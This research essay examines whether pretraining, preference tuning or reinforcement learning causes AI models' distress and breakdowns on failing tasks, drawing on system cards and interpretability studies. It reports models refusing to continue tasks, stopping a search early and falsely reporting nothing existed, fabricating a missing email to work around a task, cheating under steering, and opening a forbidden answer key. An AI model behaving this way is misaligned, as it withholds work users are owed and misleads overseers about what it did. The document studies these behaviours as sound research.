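| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | From the end of reinforcement learning | Negative affect in 3.6% of environments |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | At regular intervals in post-training, from fixed types of task | Frustration and anxiety started high, then fell to about the level of Mythos Preview |
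| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | At regular intervals in post-training | Distress about as rare as in Claude Sonnet 5, the least distressed model compared |

The average scores can't be compared directly either, because the scale changed. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a mean of 5.50 for how positive its tone was, on a scale from 1 to 9 with 5 as neutral. Three months later, it gave the same model 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The first score is an eighth of the way from neutral to the top of its scale, and the second is a twelfth. Such averages are almost useless for studying breakdowns anyway, because a few terrible runs among thousands of ordinary ones hardly affect them.

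The separate ratings of frustrated behaviour are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to have long stretches of anxious uncertainty, whereas Mythos 5 had short outbursts, often with swearing. Both became less frustrated as post-training went on. Anthropic tries to fix the training problems that produce this behaviour but is still unsure of the root cause.

Anthropic estimates that only about 1 percent of Mythos 5.1's distress in training came from broken or impossible tasks, while the rest came from tasks that were hard to do or hard to verify. Whether this counts against an explanation based on impossible tasks depends on how common such tasks were. If they made up 0.1 percent of the training tasks, they caused ten times their share of the distress, but if they made up 5 percent, they caused only a fifth of their share.

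The next system card, for Mythos 5.2, seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in its model welfare section, where the earlier cards reported affect.

### What the transcripts are missing

Showing that reinforcement learning caused the distress would require running the same tasks on the checkpoint from just before it. The figure for Mythos Preview comes only from the end of reinforcement learning, and these transcripts would look the same if the model had already reacted to failure this way after SFT.

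The measurements of Mythos 5 are better because they cover several points in training and fixed types of task. At face value, they are evidence against the persistence-pressure explanation, which predicts that frustration should have risen, because it fell. But the measurements start after post-training had begun, so frustration could have been high before post-training or risen in its first steps.

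The model was also getting better at its tasks, which could hide a rise in how often it expresses distress when it fails. Suppose it fails half of its runs early in training and 8 percent of those failures contain distress, which is 4 percent of all runs. Later it fails only a fifth of its runs and 10 percent of those failures contain distress, which is 2 percent of all runs. The overall rate has halved, even though distress has become more likely in a failed run. Testing the checkpoints on a task that they all fail would remove this problem.

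During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and fix poorly framed tasks. A fall in distress during training could therefore reflect better tasks rather than a calmer model.

An accident during the development of Mythos 5 shows that failure can produce distress without any new training. Anthropic built prototypes of a safeguard that weakened the model's capabilities while it was running, to stop people from using it to develop competing models. The prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and the model showed apparent distress similar to answer thrashing. The version Anthropic launched, since replaced, did not increase distress. Reinforcement learning gives a model many tasks it can't yet do, so transcripts from that stage would contain some distress even if the rewards didn't contribute to it.

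### Evidence against persistence pressure

OLMo's instruct models went through reinforcement learning and were still among the calmest in the Gemma study, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably lead to breakdowns. But OLMo's reinforcement learning did not include long agentic tasks, and the study fixed the number of turns in advance, so a model that had learned to make 40 attempts instead of 5 could not have done so. The result is evidence that reinforcement learning did not make OLMo much more distressed at each turn, but it provides little evidence about the effect of longer runs.

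Reinforcement learning on the model itself isn't necessary for distress either, since Gemini 3 Flash already expressed negative emotion after SFT alone.

Other evidence suggests that models trained this way sometimes stop. Several users inside Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had declared a task too difficult and refused to continue, even after several exchanges. Affect monitoring did not detect these cases, so the model may well have stopped without sounding upset.

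Anthropic also found Mythos 5 stopping early without writing down why. When asked for an exhaustive search, it made one tool call and reported that nothing relevant existed, with 2.43 million tokens left in its budget. A tool that translates activations into short descriptions suggested that the model associated the situation with a budget about to run out. The same tool produced descriptions of fatigue at the end of a long code-optimisation session. The tool can invent details, so these descriptions may not give the real reasons, but the early stops are clear from the transcripts.

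These cases fit better with a model that has learned poorly when to stop, and so quits an easy search after one call but tries a tool that returns nothing 847 times. They are hard to reconcile with the simple view that reinforcement learning removes the ability to stop. The persistence explanation would therefore apply to only some kinds of task.

Comparing generations of Claude also gives some evidence against pressure to persist as the main cause. In simulated conversations, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 began with standard apologies but became increasingly distressed if the user kept criticising them. Later models, including Mythos Preview, generally did not. The test used only 30 conversations for each type of situation, and the generations differ in far more than their reinforcement learning. Still, if pressure to persist were the main cause and developers have been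 training models for ever longer tasks, the newer models should show more distress.

Coding sessions, where persistence should matter most, don't show more negative affect either. Anthropic found it in 0.7 percent of Mythos 5.1's sessions in Claude Code, its coding tool, compared with 1.5 percent of ordinary conversations. People ask for different things in the two settings, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

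### Longer runs and breakdown rates

Reinforcement learning often makes runs longer, which can make a model look calmer or more distressed depending on what a researcher counts. Suppose a checkpoint, before agentic reinforcement learning, makes 5 attempts at an impossible task and has a 2 percent chance of starting to break down at each. Afterwards it makes 40 attempts, with a 0.5 percent chance at each. Once a breakdown starts, it lasts until the run ends.

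| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of onset per attempt | 2% | 0.5% |
| Runs with a breakdown | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Attempts that are part of a breakdown | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Runs with a breakdown by attempt 5 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Runs with a breakdown if every run lasts 40 attempts | 55.4% | 18.2% |

The later checkpoint is a quarter as likely to start breaking down at any given attempt, but almost twice as likely to break down at some point during a run. "Rate per attempt" can mean either the chance that a breakdown starts at a given attempt, which falls, or the share of attempts with distressed text, which rises because more attempts follow the start of a breakdown in a long run.

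Both results are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The rate per run matters to someone who leaves an agent running overnight. A researcher studying how reinforcement learning changed the model needs to separate the effect of run length from the effect on each attempt.

One way is to change one factor at a time. If the earlier checkpoint made 40 attempts instead of 5, its breakdown rate would rise by 45.8 percentage points, from 9.6 to 55.4 percent. Lowering the chance of onset to 0.5 percent would then reduce the rate by 37.2 points, to 18.2 percent. If the order is reversed, the lower chance of onset removes 7.1 points and the greater length then adds 15.7. Both orders give a net increase of 8.6 points and show that length increases breakdowns, but they differ on how much it contributes, so it makes sense to report both.

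The same problem affects one of Anthropic's findings. In the training of Mythos 5.1, responses in which the model was very uncertain and kept reversing its answer were three to five times as likely to express distress. Repeatedly reversing an answer could well be distressing, or at least resemble how distressed people write. But a longer response has more room for both reversals and outbursts, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Comparing responses of equal length would show how much of the association remains.

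It is harder to keep runs equal in length when the model decides when to stop. If the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning tends to give up as soon as it becomes frustrated, its runs end just before they would have turned into breakdowns. Only the calm runs continue, so the checkpoint looks more stable than it is. A researcher can keep it going by sending an automatic message each time it tries to stop, but a message such as "The tests still fail. Continue." may affect the model as a rejection would. Researchers should therefore test every checkpoint both with and without these messages.

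### The same task before, during and after agentic training

The most direct test would apply agentic reinforcement learning to an SFT checkpoint that can already use tools, saving copies after, for example, 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of training. Each copy would attempt the same long tasks, none of which appear in the training data. One task could be impossible but return ordinary error messages, and another could have a tool that returns nothing. A solvable task of similar length would show what the copies write when they are not stuck.

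Most of the evidence would come from measuring how many attempts a copy of the model makes when it is free to stop, and how often it breaks down within a fixed number of attempts.

| Attempts when free to stop | Breakdowns within a fixed number of attempts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Unchanged | Persistence gives an existing tendency more chances |
| Rise | Rise | Training adds persistence and also makes distress more likely |
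| Rise | Fall | Training makes the model calmer, but longer runs may hide this |
| Unchanged | Rise | Training changes the model's tone, and persistence is not the cause |

A second training run from the same starting checkpoint would test whether the original reward causes breakdowns by discouraging the model from stopping. It would use the same tasks plus some impossible ones, reward the model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and penalize each attempt slightly. If the original reward is the cause, the model from the second run should stop sooner on impossible tasks and break down less. If it stopped sooner but broke down just as often during the attempts it did make, the breakdowns would have another cause.

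Testing five copies on one impossible task, with and without the option to stop, would take 3,700 runs if each copy had 370 independent runs per condition. At up to 40 attempts per run, that is at most 148,000 attempts, which is feasible for a small open model. The two public OpenThinkerAgent checkpoints provide the start and end points for this comparison, but a researcher would have to repeat the training to get the points between them.

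Anthropic's measurements of Mythos 5 come fairly close to this design, since they follow fixed types of task through post-training, but they lack the earlier checkpoint and tasks that the model always fails. When Anthropic investigated a different behaviour, the overly aggressive actions of Mythos Preview, it found that many of these actions were already present in the base model and that some increased during post-training. It traced some of the undesirable behaviour to training data that had specifically reinforced it. A similar analysis of distress would help considerably to show whether the rewards are responsible.

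Anthropic also has suitable tasks. In one of its tests, the model has to do something impossible on a computer, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The model should report the problem rather than work around it, for example by writing the missing email itself. Mythos 5 worked around the problem slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and instructions that discouraged this helped. Repeating the test on checkpoints from before and during reinforcement learning, and scoring the runs for emotional tone, would show whether the model became less able to stop and whether its distress increased at the same time.

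## Emotion representations before and after post-training

A training stage can change a model's breakdown rate in two ways. It can change the model's representations, for example by making repeated failure activate something like desperation more strongly, or it can leave them unchanged and change how readily the model expresses them in text. Because the breakdown rate measures only the text, it could rise by the same amount in either case.

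A model's text can also fail to show what drives its behaviour. Added desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat in runs where its text stayed composed. When Anthropic instead suppressed the "calm" vector, the model also cheated more, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found a similar gap in OLMo 2 32B. The researchers added a direction associated with negative states to the instruct model's activations and gave the model a tool that removed the change. The model used the tool on about 35 percent of turns, compared with about 7 percent with random directions. In one reply, it called the tool while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

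### How researchers extract an emotion vector

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. The emotion vectors are directions in the space of these activations. To find them, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.

The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion e is then

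v(e) = m(e) − m,

where m(e) is the average for the stories about that emotion and m is the average over all the emotions. Subtracting m removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect things like topic or format. To measure an emotion at a given token, they compared the model's activations there with the vector.

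The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. Raising only the dose in the message, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

The same vectors respond to the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters, and they mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a signal of a character's lasting mood but found no convincing one. In a study of breakdowns, a high "desperate" reading on a user's message may therefore reflect the user's desperation rather than the assistant's. It is safer to take readings just before the model writes, or on its own words.

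### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Anthropic used these vectors to compare Sonnet 4.5's base model with the finished assistant. Both received neutral questions and emotionally challenging prompts, such as one from a user who had stopped talking to family and friends in favour of the AI. The researchers measured the vectors at the last token before the reply.

The base and finished models had similar emotional profiles, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Squared, these correlations mean that the base model's profile accounts for about 69 percent of the variation between emotions in the finished model on neutral prompts and 45 percent on challenging ones. Post-training therefore changed the profile more on challenging prompts.

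Post-training changed the profile in much the same direction on both kinds of prompt, though, with a correlation of 0.90 between the shifts. "Brooding", "gloomy", "vulnerable" and "sad" became more active, while "exuberant", "playful", "spiteful" and "obstinate" became less active. Post-training seems to have made the assistant's tone more subdued in general, not just in difficult situations.

This doesn't clearly predict more breakdowns or fewer. Gloom fits the self-reproach in some breakdowns, but panic and shouting are closer to the intense emotions that post-training reduced. Like the Gemma comparison, this one covers all of post-training at once.

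Measuring one token is reasonable for short replies. In a separate test, readings at that token correlated at 0.87 with readings over the next 20 tokens of the response. But a breakdown may take dozens of attempts to develop, and a reading before a single short reply is weak evidence of how the model reacts to its tenth failure.

The comparison also assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both models. The researchers used one set of vectors for both and did not measure whether post-training had changed their directions. If it had rotated the "gloomy" vector, some of the apparent change in gloom could come from that rotation.

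The high correlations make a large rotation unlikely, and OLMo provides more direct evidence. Berg and Kaiser built a separate vector for valence (how positive or negative a state is) at the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B. Every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. This supports the assumption for valence, but the directions for finer distinctions, such as between gloom and desperation, could still have moved more.

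### Emotion geometry in open models

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each version, Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotion categories and calculated the similarity of each of the 210 pairs. Two models have the same emotion geometry if the same pairs are close together in both.

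In five of the six families, the emotion geometries of the base and instruct models correlated at 0.92 or more. Geometries from different families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81 even though they scored at opposite ends of two measures of compliance, so models with similar emotion geometries can behave very differently.

The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose geometry changed a lot in post-training. The evidence is too weak to connect this change with the breakdowns of Gemma 3 27B. Nearly all of the 1B base model's activations point in the same direction, which Jeong warns makes its correlations unreliable. The 1B model is also much smaller, and small models generally had less organised geometry in this study.

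How researchers extract the vectors also matters. In an earlier study, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) extracted vectors both while models read emotional passages and while they wrote emotional stories. The table shows the average similarity between vectors for different emotions. Lower values mean the model separates the emotions better.

| Model | Reading: base | Reading: instruct | Writing: base | Writing: instruct |
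|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 0.596 | 0.633 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.630 | 0.606 | 0.531 | 0.493 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.597 | 0.601 | 0.439 | 0.442 |

Post-training changed the reading vectors only a little. It made the writing vectors much more distinct in the smaller Llama, slightly more distinct in the larger one and no more distinct in Mistral. Jeong concludes that post-training can strengthen a model's emotion representations during writing while barely changing how it processes emotional text. The smaller Llama's gain may instead reflect worse stories from its base model, which had not been trained to follow a request for one.

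None of this shows how strongly a model's emotion representations activate when it fails a task. Two checkpoints could represent emotions identically, yet failure could activate "desperate" in one and "calm" in the other.

### From representation to behaviour

A training stage can also change how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock asked base and post-trained models whether a human or an AI had written a German text, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

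Post-training had the opposite effect for statements containing a negation. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, a problem that post-training largely fixed.

Laubrock then swapped internal states between checkpoints to find where the changes happened. From the middle layers onwards, the states at the tokens after the text carried the changes. At these tokens, the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In some models, the representation of the text itself contributed in earlier layers. The study covers judgements rather than emotions, but two checkpoints could likewise represent a record of failure in the same way and still use it differently when they start to reply.

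Berg and Kaiser found a change of this kind for valence. Their models wrote passages about two "zones" with meaningless names and then chose one to continue in. The researchers added the valence vector while a model processed one zone's passages and switched it off before the choice. To compare the OLMo 2 checkpoints, they gave all four the same passages, so the checkpoints differed only in how they processed the text.

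The hidden valence had almost no effect on the base model's choices and a small effect after SFT. Most of the increase came with DPO, and the effect shrank slightly after RLVR. The valence direction barely changed over these stages, so DPO seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

Part of the increase may have occurred simply because the base model had not learned to base such a choice on the conversation at all. Its choices hardly depended on the wording of the passages either. The step from SFT to DPO is more informative because the SFT model could already answer questions. But choosing a zone is very different from breaking down, and Gemma 3 27B was one of two models out of seven in which the researchers found no robust effect of hidden valence.

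### Sensitivity and the threshold for saying yes

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can detect a signal from how readily they report it. Let H be the share of "yes" answers when the signal is present and F the share when it is absent. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the answer is "yes". Raising it lowers both H and F, but d′ can stay the same.

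Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) give an example from OLMo 3.1 32B in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed the model's activations while it read a sentence, either by setting some to zero at random (dropout) or by adding random noise, and then asked it whether anything had been disturbed. The fully trained model rarely said yes, although it was very good at identifying which of two sentences it was reading when the disturbance occurred.

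One possible reason was that safety training had taught the model to deny unusual internal states, so the researchers tested the model at each training stage. The base model answered at chance. After SFT, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger. DPO made "yes" answers rarer whether or not there was a disturbance, and RLVR made them slightly rarer still.

DPO also made the model answer "yes" less often to questions with no knowable answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, but not to questions whose answer was clearly yes. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the model's threshold for saying "yes" without reducing its sensitivity, and that the model had not specifically learned to deny disturbances.

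One weakness in the evidence on sensitivity is that the researchers tested each checkpoint over its own range of disturbance strengths, starting at about the level where it begins to locate the disturbed sentence. For dropout, that starting level rose from 6 percent of activations after SFT to 26 percent after DPO. DPO may therefore have made the model less sensitive to weak dropout, though the starting level for noise did not change.

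The same distinction applies to breakdowns if H is the share of runs with distressed language on a failing task and F is the share on a solvable task of similar length. Suppose a training stage reduces H from 69 percent to 7 percent. Assuming a normally distributed internal signal, there are two simple ways this could happen:

| | Failing task (H) | Solvable task (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stage | 69% | 7% | 2 |
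| After: higher threshold | 7% | 0.02% | 2 |
| After: no reaction to failure | 7% | 7% | 0 |

The two outcomes look identical on the failing task but differ on the solvable one, where about a hundred runs would be enough to tell 7 percent from almost zero. If the threshold is higher, the model still reacts to failure as strongly as before, so a harder task or a longer session might bring the distress back.

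### Training a model to express feelings

Later training can also make a model more willing to express feelings. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) applied reinforcement learning to five released assistant models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The training set had only 90 questions, such as whether the model fears death or feels resistant when someone denies its opinion. Each model wrote several answers to a question, its original version scored how human-like they were, and training favoured the higher-scoring answers.

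All five models learned to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness more strongly. The researchers also trained a second version of each with the reward reversed, to separate the effect of this reward from the general effect of extra training. Compared with the reversed versions, the expressive models resisted sycophancy better on questions that invite it, but answered less truthfully.

A little training is enough to change how readily a small model talks about feelings. Ishikawa and colleagues did not measure the models' internal states, so this training may have released existing tendencies or just taught the models to give dramatic answers. They also did not use failing tasks, which would be worth giving to both versions of each model. If the expressive version broke down more often but its emotion vectors responded to failure in the same way as the other version's, a lower threshold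 for expression would be enough to cause breakdowns.

### Disagreement among measures of distress

That test would be easy to interpret if every measure of distress rose and fell together, but in Gemma 3 27B they do not. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, put the instruct model in four difficult situations and compared each with a calmer version of the same conversation. A judge model scored frustration in the final reply from 0 to 10:

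| Situation | Difficult version | Calmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles, seven rejections | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Everyday requests, four rejections | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A hostile partner who keeps changing the goal | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| A user in crisis, no rejections | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The researchers also used probes for frustration and desperation, and asked the model to rate its own negative mood. All the measures tended to rise. The judge's score and the frustration probe rose most on everyday requests, the model's own rating with the hostile partner, and the desperation probe with the user in crisis. On the puzzles, the judge's frustration scores were high, but the frustration probe did not change significantly. The desperation probe may have responded partly to the user's desperation, since the crisis situation involved no failure by the model.

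After seven rejections, Gemma broke rules in 65 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. The odds of rule-breaking were about 31 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in either probe's reading, but the judge's score did not predict rule-breaking. Comparing checkpoints by the judge's score alone could therefore miss a change that affects behaviour.

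The probes may not measure a cause of the rule-breaking, though. Strengthening the desperation direction reduced rule-breaking slightly, about as much as a random direction did. Jhaveri and colleagues consider this weak evidence because their changes to the activations were small.

Their last experiment shows a good way to compare checkpoints. They fine-tuned Gemma in five ways and had every version continue the same conversations, which the original instruct model (called the base model in the paper) had written. Since the text was identical, differences in the readings had to come from the weights. All five versions had lower probe readings, wrote less frustrated replies and broke fewer rules than the original. They also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement was not specific to rejection.

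### If pretraining supplies the emotions and later training sets their expression

The studies above fit fairly well with the hypothesis that pretraining supplies a model's emotion representations and post-training mostly determines how the model uses and expresses them. However, none of them tracked a base model's emotion vectors through a long failing task.

Pretraining imitation still explains where the material for a breakdown comes from. But it was already a weak explanation for the difference between Gemma and OLMo, and the similarity of emotion maps across model families makes it weaker. Defending it would require showing that failure activates despair more strongly in Gemma's base model than in OLMo's.

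Apology training is a more plausible explanation in one respect, because preference tuning would only have to make the model readier to express self-reproach that it can already represent. But in OLMo 3.1, DPO made the model more reluctant to say yes when it was uncertain, so preference tuning can also push towards restraint. The DPO repair of Gemma reduced the internal signs of emotion as well as the distressed text, which shows that preference tuning can change more than how readily a model expresses emotion.

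This evidence does little to support or weaken the persistence-pressure explanation. RLVR had only small effects in both OLMo studies, but neither study used long tasks. The explanation also doesn't require new representations to form, only that runs get longer.

Researchers could test all three explanations by giving every checkpoint the same record of failure and measuring both its emotion vectors and what it writes next. If the picture is right, the explanations predict:

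| Explanation | Emotion vectors on the same record | Distressed text on the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining imitation | "Desperate" already active in the base model | Already noticeable in the base model |
| Apology training | Little change at preference tuning | Rises at preference tuning |
| Persistence pressure | Little change at reinforcement learning | Little change, but longer runs when the model can choose when to stop |

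If the "desperate" vector instead became much more active at one of the later stages, that stage would have changed how the model reacts to failure, not only how readily it writes about that reaction.
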